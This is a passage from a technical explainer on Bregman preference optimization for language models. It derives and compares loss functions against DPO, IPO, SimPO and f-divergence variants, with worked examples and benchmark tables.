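R_data no longer appears in this loss. By Theorem 3 of the paper, the average loss differs from the average Bregman divergence between R_data and R only by a constant. The divergence is zero only where the two ratios agree. By Theorem 2, with full support and a sufficiently flexible model, the policy that minimizes the loss is the optimal policy for every valid h.

We can check Theorem 3 on the example. Take h(R) = R log R − R, and suppose the model ratio is 0.5 for (A, B) and therefore 2 for (B, A). The average loss is 0.384, compared with 0.168 at the true ratios of 0.25 and 4. The difference, 0.216, equals the Bregman divergence computed directly from the true ratios.

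Because of reversal, the choice of which distribution to put in the numerator also doesn't affect the loss, although it matters elsewhere in density-ratio estimation. If we swap the two distributions, the estimate for a labeled pair becomes 1/R and the estimate for its reversal becomes R. This gives the same three terms, so the loss is unchanged.

### Logistic, KLIEP and LSIF losses

The logistic case uses h(R) = [R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R)]/2, which has the derivative h'(R) = ½ log[R/(1 + R)]. The first two terms of the loss, h'(R)R − h(R), simplify to ½ log(1 + R). Replacing R with 1/R in the derivative gives h'(1/R) = ½ log[1/(1 + R)], so the last term, −h'(1/R), is also ½ log(1 + R). The sum is log(1 + R), which is the DPO loss.

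For KLIEP, h'(R) = log R. The first two terms reduce to R, and the last is −log(1/R) = log R, so the loss is R + log R.

For LSIF, Kim and colleagues use h(R) = (R − 1)², which is twice the version written as (R − 1)²/2. The first two terms give R² − 1 and the last gives 2 − 2/R. Their sum, without the constant, is R² − 2/R.

All three have their minimum in the same place. The table shows the average loss in the example for several values of the model ratio on (A, B). Values are comparable only within a row.

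| Loss | R = 1 (start of training) | R = 0.5 | R = 0.25 (true ratio) | R = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO), log(1 + R) | 0.693 | 0.544 | 0.500 | 0.534 |
| KLIEP, R + log R | 1.000 | 0.384 | 0.168 | 0.452 |
| LSIF, R² − 2/R | −1.000 | −2.400 | −3.250 | −0.038 |

LSIF penalizes overshooting much more heavily than the logistic loss does. At R = 0.125, the policy is too confident in A by a factor of two, and the LSIF loss has risen almost to zero, well above its value at the start of training. The logistic loss has also risen, but it is still below its starting value. LSIF rises more because it squares the model ratio, which is now 8 on the pairs that B won.

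These minima exist because the example has labels in both directions. If there were only one comparison and A won it, all three losses would keep falling as R approached zero. This is the train-loss hacking that Kato and Teshima described. Here, the labeled pair is the denominator point and its reversal is the numerator point.

### What the generator function changes

Differentiating the loss with respect to R gives the gradient for one pair:

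G(R) ∇R, where G(R) = h''(R)R + h''(1/R)/R².

Both terms of G are positive because h is strictly convex, so a training step on any single pair is in the direction −∇R, toward lower R. The generator function h determines only the size of the step.

The choice of h can also affect the direction of a batch update, because the update is a weighted sum over pairs. Suppose one pair pulls the parameters north and another pulls them east. Equal weights move them northeast, but a weight four times as large on the first pair moves them mostly north. Pairs often pull in different directions because a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training that stops early will end at different parameter values under different losses.

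G alone doesn't determine how much a pair counts, because ∇R shrinks as R falls. Since R = exp(−m), ∇R = −R∇m, so the push on the log probabilities of the two responses is β R G(R). For DPO, G is 1/(1 + R) and the push is β R/(1 + R), which equals the weight β σ(−m) in the original DPO gradient.

| Loss | h(R) | Loss for one pair | G(R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | [R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R)]/2 | log(1 + R) | 1/(1 + R) |
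| KLIEP | R log R − R | R + log R | 1 + 1/R |
| LSIF | (R − 1)² | R² − 2/R | 2R + 2/R² |
| Basu | (R^(1+λ) − R)/λ | R^(1+λ) − (1 + 1/λ) R^(−λ) | (1 + λ)(R^λ + R^(−λ−1)) |
| SBA | (R^(1+λ) − R)/[sλ(1 + λ)] | R^(1+λ)/[s(1 + λ)] − R^(−λ)/(sλ) | (R^λ + R^(−λ−1))/s |

### Scaled Basu's power divergence

Kim and colleagues write the parameter of Basu's power divergence as λ and allow any value above −1; λ = 0 gives KLIEP and λ = 1 gives LSIF. The drawback of this divergence is the factor 1 + λ in G(R), which multiplies every gradient by the same amount without changing the pairs' relative weights. At the start of training R = 1, so G is 2(1 + λ), compared with ½ for DPO. The gradient is then 8 times as large as DPO's at λ = 1 and 16 times as large at λ = 3, so a learning rate that suits DPO may be far too high.

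Scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA) divides h by s(1 + λ), where s is a constant. This makes G(1) equal to 2/s, which is ½ for every λ when s = 4. With that choice, an SBA run begins with gradients of the same size as a DPO run's, so the same learning rate is a reasonable starting point.

In a dialogue test, the gradient norm under the unscaled loss grew with λ, and training failed with invalid numbers at λ = 1.2 and above. SBA kept gradients close to DPO's and trained at every value tried up to λ = 3. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to excessive gradients. That can't be the whole explanation, because the dialogue runs used RMSprop, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. This division should mostly cancel a constant factor. Numerical overflow or a fixed cap on gradient size may also have contributed.

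Once the scale is fixed, λ controls which pairs influence training most. The table lists R G(R), the size of the gradient on the log probabilities, in multiples of β with s = 4.

| Loss | R = 4 (ranked wrongly) | R = 1 (start) | R = 0.25 | R = 0.01 (ranked correctly, very confident) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| SBA, λ = 0 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
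| SBA, λ = 1 | 4.06 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 25.00 |

In every row, the push at R = 4 is four times the push at R = 0.25, so the SBA losses also balance at the true ratio, as DPO does in the example.

The last column shows the main difference. DPO practically stops training on a pair once the model ranks it correctly with confidence. At λ = 0 the push levels off at a quarter of β, and at λ = 1 it increases as the model becomes more confident. Kim and colleagues present the choice of λ as a way to control how much confident pairs count, citing evidence that DPO is sensitive to data quality. A large λ creates a feedback loop when each pair has a single label, because a larger margin strengthens the push that widens it.

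The SBA loss is the same at λ and at −1 − λ, because replacing one with the other only swaps the two powers of R. For example, λ = −0.9 gives the same loss as λ = −0.1. The midpoint is λ = −0.5, where the loss with s = 4 is √R. A search over λ can skip values below −0.5, since they only repeat the losses from values above it.

### The training algorithm

BPO differs from DPO in one step of the training loop. The procedure is as follows:

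1. Copy the supervised fine-tuned model to create the policy, and keep the original as the frozen reference.
2. Until training converges, repeat steps 3 to 6.
3. Draw a batch of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response.
4. Compute the log probability of both responses under both policies, form the margin m, and set R = exp(−m).
5. Compute h'(R)R − h(R) − h'(1/R) for each pair and average over the batch.
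6. Calculate the gradient of this average and update the policy.
7. When training has converged, return the policy.

For example, suppose the policy gives the chosen response a log probability of −40 and the rejected one −55, while the reference gives −42 and −54. Relative to the reference, the chosen response's log probability is 2 higher and the rejected one's is 1 lower, so the log density ratios differ by 3. At β = 0.1 the margin is 0.3 and R is 0.741. The DPO loss for the pair is 0.554, and the SBA loss is 0.861 at λ = −0.5 and −0.269 at λ = 1. A negative value is normal because these losses omit constants and some have no lower bound.

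Steps 3 and 4 are the same in DPO, and step 5 adds only a few arithmetic operations on numbers that DPO already computes. Kim and colleagues report the same training time for BPO as for the other methods they ran, under 10 hours per experiment on four GPUs.

### Clipping the model ratio

The printed algorithm omits the clipping that the experiments needed. Kim and colleagues found that gradients sometimes became very large when R was close to zero, so they clipped R from below. In the runs that replaced R with SimPO's ratio, they also clipped that ratio from above.

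| Experiment | Ratio | Range for R | Margins at the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | DPO | at least 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Summarization, GPT-J | DPO | at least 0.025 | 3.7 |
| Chat, Mistral-7B | DPO | at least 0.003 | 5.8 |
| Chat, Mistral-7B | SimPO | 0.01 to 30 | 4.6 and −3.4 |
| Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SimPO | 0.01 to 100 | 4.6 and −4.6 |

An ordinary clip has zero gradient outside its range. With a lower limit of 0.01, a pair stops contributing to the gradient once the model's odds that the chosen response beats the rejected one exceed 100 to 1. At β = 0.1, this happens when their log density ratios differ by more than about 46, or 0.23 per token if both responses are 200 tokens long.

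The lower limit does not change the optimum for preference odds less extreme than 100 to 1. In the example, the policy still settles at R = 0.25. But if annotators preferred A in 99.9% of comparisons, R would stop near 0.01 instead of reaching 0.001, so Theorem 2 would no longer hold exactly. Clipping also prevents the KLIEP and LSIF losses from falling without bound on single-label pairs, though the model can still push every such pair to the boundary, whatever its true odds.

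The need for the lower limit depends on λ. At λ = 1 the push grows like 1/R, so an unclipped pair at R = 0.001 would count 500 times as much as at the start of training. At λ = −0.5, the setting in all the summarization and chat experiments, the push already fades as R approaches zero, so the lower limit mainly removes confident pairs from training slightly earlier. The upper limit is less desirable because pairs with R above 30 or 100 are those the model ranks most wrongly, and an ordinary clip stops it from learning from them at all.

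### Replacing R with another model's ratio

The derivation uses the policy only through R, so the same losses can be combined with other definitions of the ratio. One is f-DPO, which replaces the KL penalty with another divergence defined by a convex function f. Its model ratio is

R = exp{−β f'[π(w)/π_ref(w)] + β f'[π(l)/π_ref(l)]}.

Choosing f(u) = u log u recovers the ordinary ratio. The logistic h then gives the original f-DPO loss, and any other h gives a new one. Reversing the pair still turns R into 1/R, so the optimum still doesn't depend on h, but it is now the optimum for a different penalty. With f(u) = −log u and β = 0.1, the optimal policy in the example is (0.965, 0.035), whereas the usual penalty gives odds of a million to one. Kim and colleagues also rewrite some versions of f-PO, another generalization of DPO, in this form.

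SimPO, a 2024 method, has no reference policy and divides each log probability by the number of tokens in the response. Define

d = β [log π(w)/|w| − log π(l)/|l|],

where |w| and |l| are the lengths. SimPO's model ratio is R = exp(γ − d), and γ is a target margin that the chosen response should exceed. If the length-normalized log probabilities are similar at the start, R begins near exp(γ) instead of 1, so s = 4 no longer matches the logistic gradient. Kim and colleagues adjust s to compensate. For γ = 1 and λ = −0.5, the matching value is about 4.5.

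SimPO's ratio has another problem that rescaling cannot fix. Reversing the pair changes the sign of d but not of γ, so the ratio becomes exp(γ + d), while 1/R is exp(d − γ). These are equal only when γ = 0. For any other γ, the step that removed the unknown data ratio is invalid, and the optimum depends on h. If A wins 80% of comparisons and γ = 1, the logistic loss is lowest when exp(d), the length-normalized counterpart of the odds raised to the power β, is about 8.6, while the SBA loss at λ = −0.5 is lowest when exp(d) is 4.

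In that SBA loss, √R equals exp(γ/2) exp(−d/2), so the target margin γ affects training only by multiplying the loss by a constant and through the clipping limits. Kim and colleagues used λ = −0.5 with SimPO's ratio for both Mistral and Llama. For Mistral they also blended in the logistic loss, in which γ still has its usual effect. Such a blend is itself a BPO loss, because a weighted sum of strictly convex functions is strictly convex. Applying BPO to SimPO can therefore change the training target as well as the weighting of pairs, and comparing BPO with SimPO measures the combined effect of both changes.

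### Availability in training libraries

BPO is not a built-in option in TRL, Hugging Face's training library. A 2026 version of the DPO trainer's manual lists 15 loss types, including hinge, squared-error and noise-robust losses, but not BPO, SBA, KLIEP or LSIF. The similarly named "bco_pair" is a different method that trains a binary classifier on individual responses. TRL also offers f-DPO with four divergences through a separate setting. EasyDeL, another training library, has many of the same loss types as TRL, and Twinkle's *DPO Loss* offers logistic, hinge, squared-error (IPO) and KTO losses.

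Adding the loss takes little work. Hugging Face's guide *Training customization* recommends subclassing the DPO trainer and replacing its loss function, while inheriting data preparation, logging and checkpointing. Its example computes the difference between the two log density ratios and applies a hinge loss. For BPO, the last line would instead multiply this difference by −β, exponentiate the result to get R, and apply one of the formulas above. Kim and colleagues print a short PyTorch function for the DPO and SBA losses, but it omits the clipping, which has to be added separately.

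## What the Bregman family adds to losses of the reward margin

The model ratio is R = exp(−m), so every BPO loss is a function φ(m) of the reward margin alone. Such losses were in use before BPO. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of losses, GPO, from almost any convex function of the margin that slopes downward at m = 0. The family includes DPO's logistic loss, the squared loss of IPO (identity preference optimization) and the hinge loss of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). The Bregman derivation picks out the margin losses that have the same optimum as DPO, rather than supplying a new kind of loss. A short test on the slope of φ is enough to recognize them.

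### A condition on the slope

The derivative of a BPO loss with respect to R is h''(R)R + h''(1/R)/R². Since R falls at the rate R as m rises,

φ'(m) = −[R² h''(R) + h''(1/R)/R].

Changing the sign of m swaps R and 1/R, which leaves the same two terms, each multiplied by 1/R. Every BPO loss therefore satisfies

φ'(−m) = e^m φ'(m).

Now suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability p, and let m be A's margin over B. The pairs that A won cost φ(m) and those that B won cost φ(−m), so the expected loss is pφ(m) + (1 − p)φ(−m). Its derivative is

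pφ'(m) − (1 − p)φ'(−m) = φ'(m)[p − (1 − p)e^m].

Because φ' is always negative, the expected loss falls as m increases until e^m reaches p/(1 − p), then rises. Its only minimum is therefore at m = log(p/(1 − p)), even if φ is not convex. At p = 0.8, the minimum is at log 4, or about 1.39, for every h.

The argument also runs backwards. If the expected loss is lowest at the log-odds for every p, setting its derivative to zero there gives the same condition. And any smooth, strictly decreasing φ that meets the condition comes from a generator function, which we can find by setting

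h''(R) = −φ'(m)/(2R²), with m = −log R,

and integrating twice. Putting this h'' into the formula for φ' returns the original slope. For the logistic loss it gives 1/(2R(1 + R)), the second derivative of DPO's generator.

To see why h has no effect on the optimum, we can write the slope as φ'(m) = −e^(−m/2) k(m). The condition then becomes k(m) = k(−m). In the example, A's wins push the margin up with strength 0.8 e^(−m/2) k(m), and B's wins push it down with strength 0.2 e^(m/2) k(m). Both strengths include the factor k(m), so it cancels where they balance. Losses in the Bregman family differ only in k. A designer can give correctly ranked pairs any positive weighting, but symmetry then determines the weighting of wrongly ranked pairs.

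### Proper losses and the logistic link

A proper loss reproduces the true preference probabilities at its minimum, given unlimited data. When the model outputs a margin, this also requires a link, a rule for converting margins into probabilities. Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, use a standard formula for the link. If a score v costs ℓ₁(v) when the label is positive and ℓ₋₁(v) when it is negative, the corresponding probability is

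1 / [1 − ℓ₁'(v)/ℓ₋₁'(v)].

For preference pairs, the two losses are φ(m) and φ(−m), and the formula becomes 1/[1 + φ'(m)/φ'(−m)]. This equals σ(m) exactly when φ'(−m) = e^m φ'(m). BPO losses are therefore the smooth proper margin losses whose link is the logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

Menon and Ong also explain why a proper loss amounts to a Bregman divergence between odds as well as between probabilities. If f(u) generates the divergence between probabilities, then (1 + z) f(z/(1 + z)) generates one between the odds z. They were concerned that converting probabilities to odds might magnify errors uncontrollably, since moving from a probability of 0.99 to 0.995 roughly doubles the odds. The identity gives the exact weight each error receives. For DPO, the gap between the average loss on a pair and its minimum is the KL divergence from the true preference probabilities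 to the model's. In the example, a model ratio of 0.5 on (A, B) gives a predicted probability of 2/3 instead of 0.8, so the gap is 0.044.

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) connects preference optimization to proper losses more broadly. It replaces Bradley-Terry with a general model of choice in which annotators may decline to choose. Its main theorem is that any strictly increasing function of −m can form part of a strictly proper loss, under any strictly increasing link. The function need not be convex, but the squared loss fails because it increases again at large margins.

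This guarantee is weaker than the slope condition because it fixes the loss for one label and leaves the other free. If the loss is e^(−m) when A wins, properness with a logistic link requires a loss of m when B wins. But preference training applies the same function to every pair, so the loss when B wins is e^m. If A wins 80% of the time, the expected loss 0.8e^(−m) + 0.2e^m is lowest at m = ½ log 4, or 0.69, which the logistic link converts to a preference probability of 67% instead of 80%.

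### Where other losses have their minimum

The table shows the margin that minimizes the expected loss at three values of p. The last column gives the policy's odds of A to B at p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, assuming the reference policy gives both responses equal probability.

| Loss | Margin at p = 0.6 | Margin at p = 0.8 | Margin at p = 1 | Policy odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any BPO loss, including DPO | 0.41 | 1.39 | unlimited | 1,048,576 |
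| Squared (IPO), (m − 1)² | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 | 403 |
| Hinge (SLiC), max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 1 or more | 22,026 |
| Exponential, e^(−m) | 0.20 | 0.69 | unlimited | 1,024 |
| Pairwise f-PO, Jeffrey divergence | 0.23 | 0.78 | unlimited | about 2,500 |
| Pairwise EXO, labels smoothed by 0.001 | 1.38 | 4.14 | 6.91 | about 10¹⁸ |

The squared loss (m − c)² has its minimum at m = c(2p − 1), or 0.6c in the example. This margin is linear in the preference probability, so it stays finite even when A always wins. IPO therefore has a different target from DPO. Tang and colleagues point out that the reward that minimizes the squared loss is, up to scale and a constant, the probability that a response beats a random response from the data. That probability is a meaningful target whether or not preferences follow Bradley-Terry.

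The squared loss has a drawback when pairs share responses. Suppose A beats B at odds of 4 to 1, B beats C at 2 to 1 and A beats C at 8 to 1. A BPO loss can fit all three pairs exactly. The margins that minimize the squared loss on each pair separately are 0.60c, 0.33c and 0.78c, but the model can't fit all three because A's margin over C must equal the sum of the other two. If annotators see the pairs equally often, the fitted margins are 0.55c, 0.28c and 0.83c.

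The hinge loss recovers which response people prefer but not how strongly. For margins m between −1 and 1, its expected value is the straight line 1 − (2p − 1)m, where p is the probability that the response is preferred, so the minimum is at m = 1 whenever 1/2 < p < 1. A response that wins 51% of its comparisons therefore gets the same margin as one that wins 99%.

Tang and colleagues also list the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^m)², as a candidate that no preference method had used. It equals (1 − σ(m))², the squared error in the predicted probability. It passes the slope test, with a generator satisfying h''(R) = 1/(1 + R)³, so it belongs to the Bregman family, unlike IPO's squared error in the margin.

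### Pairwise f-PO and EXO

The full form of f-PO trains the policy to match DPO's optimal policy by minimizing an f-divergence. This keeps DPO's optimal policy as the target but requires a reward model and estimates of the normalizing sums. The pairwise version takes less compute and applies f to M = σ(m), the model's probability that the chosen response is preferred.

With the Jeffrey divergence, f(M) = (M − 1) log M, and the expected loss in the example is

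0.8(M − 1) log M − 0.2 M log(1 − M).

It is lowest at M = 0.686, so the model underestimates how often people prefer A.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that the Jeffrey version has a different optimum from DPO, but they state the wrong condition for it. They rewrite the loss as −log(M^(1−M)), treat M^(1−M) as the probability of the observed label, and infer that it must equal p, which would give M = 0.58 at p = 0.8. But M^(1−M) and (1 − M)^M can't be the probabilities of the two labels, because they don't sum to 1. At M = 0.5, they sum to 1.41. For an evenly split pair, their condition gives M = 0.35 whichever response comes first, although the values of M for the two orders must sum to 1. The true minimum for that pair is at M = 0.5. Their conclusion still holds because, at p = 0.8, the Jeffrey loss has its minimum at M = 0.686 and DPO has its minimum at M = 0.8.

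Label smoothing replaces the hard label (1, 0) with something like (0.999, 0.001). This brings back a term for the losing response and moves the Jeffrey minimum from 0.69 to 0.92. Smoothing of 0.001, which Kim and colleagues used in their f-PO runs, can therefore determine whether the target is above or below the true preference probability.

EXO (efficient exact optimization) starts from the observation that DPO's loss corresponds to a forward KL divergence between the optimal policy and the policy in training. It uses the reverse KL divergence instead. The pairwise version measures the divergence from the model's probabilities (M, 1 − M) to the smoothed label (1 − ε, ε), and its expected value is lowest at

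m = (2p − 1) log[(1 − ε)/ε].

This is the same straight-line rule as IPO's, with c = 6.91 when ε = 0.001. In the example, the preference probability is 0.984. Less smoothing makes c larger, so ε affects the policy in a way that a user might expect only β to.

### Changing the penalty instead of the loss

f-DPO keeps the logistic loss and changes the KL penalty instead. If u is a response's density ratio, policy over reference, the margin is β[f'(u_w) − f'(u_l)]. The best margin in the example is still log 4, but it now corresponds to a different policy.

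To find that policy, maximize reward minus β times the new penalty. The solution satisfies r(y) − βf'(u(y)) = c for every response, where the constant c ensures that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the policy gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) (f')⁻¹([r(y) − c]/β).

Kim and colleagues instead apply the inverse function to r(y)/β and divide the result by a normalizing sum. This works for the KL penalty because the inverse is an exponential, so a constant added to the exponent becomes a factor multiplying the result. For most other penalties, it gives an incorrect policy.

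Chi-squared preference optimization belongs to the same group. It adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, so f'(u) = u + log u. The extra u matters most for responses that the reference policy almost never produces. Suppose the reward for such a response is log 4 higher than for a typical response with a density ratio of 1. At β = 0.1, its density ratio can reach about a million under the KL penalty, but only about 12 under the combined penalty. In the two-response example, the effect is much smaller because neither ratio can exceed 2. The odds of A to B fall from 1,048,576 to about 142,000, and the policy still practically never produces B.

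f-DPO lets a user choose how strongly to discourage different departures from the reference policy, while BPO keeps that choice fixed and lets the user decide how training reaches the optimum. If the two methods give different results in an experiment, either choice could be the cause.

### The shapes of the SBA losses

With s = 4, scaled Basu's power divergence gives the margin loss

φ(m) = e^(−(1+λ)m)/[4(1 + λ)] − e^(λm)/(4λ).

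For λ between −1 and 0, both terms are decaying exponentials with positive coefficients, so the loss is convex and stays above zero. As λ approaches 0, the loss tends to (e^(−m) − m)/4 plus a constant, which approaches a straight line with slope −¼ as m grows. For λ above 0, the second term falls faster and faster as m grows, so the loss has no lower bound.

These last losses also stop being convex early in training, becoming concave once m exceeds log[(1 + λ)/λ]/(1 + 2λ). This threshold is 0.55 at λ = 0.5, 0.23 at λ = 1 and 0.04 at λ = 3. At λ = 1, it corresponds to a predicted preference probability of only 56%. The expected loss still has a single minimum, at the log-odds, if both labels occur. If a pair has only one label, clipping determines the stopping point.

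The symmetric factor k makes the family's members easier to compare. For SBA with s = 4, k is ½ cosh((λ + ½)m), where cosh t = (e^t + e^(−t))/2. In the table, "push" means the size of the slope. It is 0.5 at the start of training in every row, with the Savage loss doubled to match the others.

| Loss | k(m) | Push at R = 100 (ranked very wrongly) | Push at R = 0.01 (ranked correctly, very confident) |
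|---|---|---|---|
| Savage, doubled | ½ / cosh³(m/2) | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Logistic (DPO) | ½ / cosh(m/2) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 | ½ | 5 | 0.05 |
| SBA, λ = 0 | ½ cosh(m/2) | 25 | 0.25 |
| SBA, λ = 1 | ½ cosh(3m/2) | 2,500 | 25 |

In each row, the first push is 100 times the second, as the slope condition requires, but the losses otherwise behave very differently. If an annotator mislabels a pair about which the model is already confident, the Savage loss gives that pair almost no weight, while the loss at λ = 1 gives it 5,000 times the weight of a pair at the start of training.

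The logistic loss is not an SBA loss at any λ. SBA's k is always at least ½, and DPO's is at most ½. The closest SBA loss is at λ = −0.5, which Kim and colleagues describe as closely resembling DPO. The two are similar near the start of training but less so for badly ranked pairs, where the slope of the SBA loss with respect to the reward margin can grow without limit, while DPO's never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

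### The exponential loss at λ = −0.5

At λ = −0.5 and s = 4, the SBA loss is √R, which equals exp(−m/2). This is an exponential margin loss, the kind used by AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Kim and colleagues used these values of λ and s in all their summarization and chat experiments.

The exponential loss was already on the 2024 list. Tang and colleagues write it as exp(−βρ), where ρ is the difference between the two responses' log density ratios and βρ is the margin. They note that no existing preference method used it and include it in their experiments. SBA's version is exp(−βρ/2), so Tang and colleagues' loss at a given β is identical to SBA's at 2β.

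That factor of two changes the target. At β = 0.1, exp(−βρ) leads to odds of 1,024 to 1 in the example, compared with about a million to 1 for DPO and SBA. Swapping it into a DPO run without adjusting β would therefore change both the target and the weighting of pairs. The exponential shape is not new, but at this setting BPO adds the scaling that keeps DPO's target and a proof that it does.

In their work on density-ratio estimation, Menon and Ong find that the exponential loss weights errors around a ratio value c in proportion to c^(−3/2), which matches the power of h'' at λ = −0.5. Their experiments suggest some caution about this loss, because its ranking against several others reversed between two problems where they used estimated density ratios to correct for covariate shift. On a synthetic regression problem, the exponential loss had the lowest error, 0.674 compared with 0.689 for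 logistic regression. On Amazon reviews, it had the highest, 0.202 compared with 0.132, and was worse than making no correction (0.158). These were small models with a different task, so the ranking may not carry over to language models.

### Small margins and tuned β

All BPO losses are nearly the same when margins are small, so the choice of h has little effect until training has produced fairly large margins. Differentiating the slope condition at m = 0 gives φ''(0) = −φ'(0)/2 for every generator h. Two losses with the same slope at m = 0 therefore also have the same curvature there, and they differ only from the third order on. Increasing m from 0 to 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.139 for DPO, 0.139 for SBA at λ = −0.5 and 0.144 for SBA at λ = 1. Increasing m from 0 to 3 lowers it by 0.64, 0.78 and 4.90, respectively.

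Tang and colleagues use the same expansion to explain regularization. The first-order term raises the margin, and the second-order term keeps the policy near the reference. The strength of the regularization depends on β times the ratio of the loss's curvature to its slope at zero. That ratio is ½ for every BPO loss and 1 for the squared loss (m − 1)². A fixed β therefore regularizes about equally strongly across the Bregman family at the start of training, but not across all margin losses.

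Their experiments compare six losses on summarization: logistic, exponential, Savage, hinge, squared and truncated squared. An 11-billion-parameter preference model supplied the "true" judgments. For each loss, they trained with a range of β values for 20,000 steps and plotted win rate against the KL divergence from the starting model. The curves looked alike, peaking at similar win rates and divergences. The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and about 10 for most of the others. The exponential loss seemed slightly better than the rest, though perhaps not significantly. In a second test, where a prompted PaLM-2 model judged 2,000 summaries, the losses also performed about equally well once β was well chosen.

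This is fairly strong evidence that the shape of the loss matters less than β, at least for win rates on this task. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of SBA at λ = 0 and above, because SBA then gives confident pairs much more weight than any of the six losses does.

### Pairs with only one label

The shared optimum helps little on pairs with a single label, because the margin that minimizes the loss on such a pair is infinite. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) state this for the logistic loss in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* and exclude such deterministic preferences from their main results.

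No choice of h can avoid the problem, because a loss with a finite minimum at p = 1 has to stop falling somewhere, and the slope condition keeps φ' negative everywhere. IPO can stop at m = c because it doesn't estimate log-odds. Tang and colleagues illustrate the difference with three responses and three comparisons, in which the first response beats both others and the second beats the third. Training with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses keeps raising the probability of the best response, while training with the squared and hinge losses stops short of a deterministic policy.

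BPO losses differ in how fast they increase the margin. Suppose the margin of a single-label pair could change freely, starting at zero and moving downhill at a speed equal to the slope of its loss. It would reach 4.6, where R = 0.01, after 104 units of time under DPO, 36 under SBA at λ = −0.5, 16 at λ = 0 and 3.3 at λ = 1. At λ = 1, it would reach infinity at time 3.34. Real training moves many pairs at once through shared parameters, so only the order of these numbers is informative. On single-label pairs, λ partly controls how far the policy gets before training ends.

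### Preferences that violate Bradley-Terry

The optimality theorem also requires preferences that some set of rewards can reproduce. Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences are from meeting this condition. For three responses A, B and C, they add the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Under Bradley-Terry, the rewards cancel and the sum is zero. The average squared sum over random triples, which they call the triangle-curl, is zero only if the preferences follow Bradley-Terry.

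Preferences can fail the test without being circular. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 80% of comparisons. The ranking is consistent, but under Bradley-Terry A would have to beat C in 16 of 17 comparisons, or about 94%. The sum around the triangle is log 4 instead of zero.

No policy can match all three odds, so each loss yields a different compromise among them. The table assumes that annotators see the three pairs equally often, that the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability, and that β = 0.1.

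| Loss | Margin of A over B, and of B over C | Margin of A over C | Policy odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.97 | 1.94 | about 16,500 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 | 0.92 | 1.85 | about 10,300 |
| LSIF (SBA, λ = 1) | 0.79 | 1.58 | about 2,800 |

The compromise also depends on how often annotators see each pair, because a more common pair has more influence on it.

A larger model doesn't help either. Wills and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently flexible model, DPO's smallest possible excess loss is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. In the example, if both responses in each comparison are drawn independently and uniformly from A, B and C, this bound is 0.018 and the actual excess is 0.012. They also prove a lower bound, proportional to the triangle-curl, for models with bounded scores when preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. These bounds apply only to the logistic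 loss, but the underlying obstacle affects every method that gives each response one score, including all of BPO. The size of the triangle-curl in real preference datasets is still unknown.

### Both responses can lose probability

Both responses can also become less likely while the margin stays correct, and no choice of h prevents this. The gradient for a pair is always φ'(m) times the gradient of m, so changing h can scale the gradient but cannot add a term that raises both probabilities.

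Wills and colleagues make the same point about contextual preference accuracy, which measures how often the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability relative to the other response than the reference policy does. A policy can score perfectly on it and still favor the worse response. If the reference policy prefers B by 99 to 1 and β = 1, the optimal policy in the example still produces B 96% of the time.

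Before training reaches the optimum, a policy with a lower loss is not necessarily better. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows this with three responses, known Bradley-Terry preferences and many randomly chosen policies. In some pairs of these policies, the one with the lower DPO loss also has the lower win rate.

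## How Bregman preference optimization performs on dialogue, summarization and chat benchmarks

In theory every Bregman loss leads to the same policy, so any benefit from replacing the logistic loss can only be found by testing trained models. Kim and colleagues compared BPO with DPO on dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, summarization with GPT-J, and open-ended chat with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best BPO run beat DPO each time, but most of the margins are small compared with the noise, and the best-known result, on Llama, uses a ratio that leaves out the reference policy.

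### Dialogue on Anthropic-HH

Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B for one epoch on the 161,000 preferred responses in Anthropic-HH. They then trained a copy of that model with each loss for one more epoch, using the same learning rate, a β of 0.1 and a batch size of 64. For 100 random test prompts, GPT-4 compared each model's response with the one the dataset marks as preferred, and separately with a response from the fine-tuned starting model. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, so each win rate is based on 200 judgments.

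The evaluation also measured diversity, since a policy that matches its target distribution shouldn't keep giving the same few answers. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Self-BLEU measures how much five responses to the same prompt overlap, so lower is better.

| Method | Win rate against preferred responses (%) | Win rate against starting model (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
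|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.5 | – | 3.508 | 0.096 |
| DPO | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.801 | 0.145 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5 | 55.5 | 3.354 | 0.088 |
| f-DPO, α-divergence | 47.5 | 64.0 | 3.125 | 0.123 |
| f-DPO, Jensen-Shannon | 52.0 | 70.0 | 2.723 | 0.139 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared | 53.5 | 72.0 | 2.369 | 0.134 |
| f-PO, Jeffrey | 51.5 | 68.0 | 2.436 | 0.166 |
| f-PO, Jensen-Shannon | 54.5 | 76.0 | 2.531 | 0.154 |
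| f-PO, α-divergence | 52.0 | 75.5 | 2.298 | 0.168 |
| f-PO, reverse KL | 49.5 | 70.5 | 2.321 | 0.182 |
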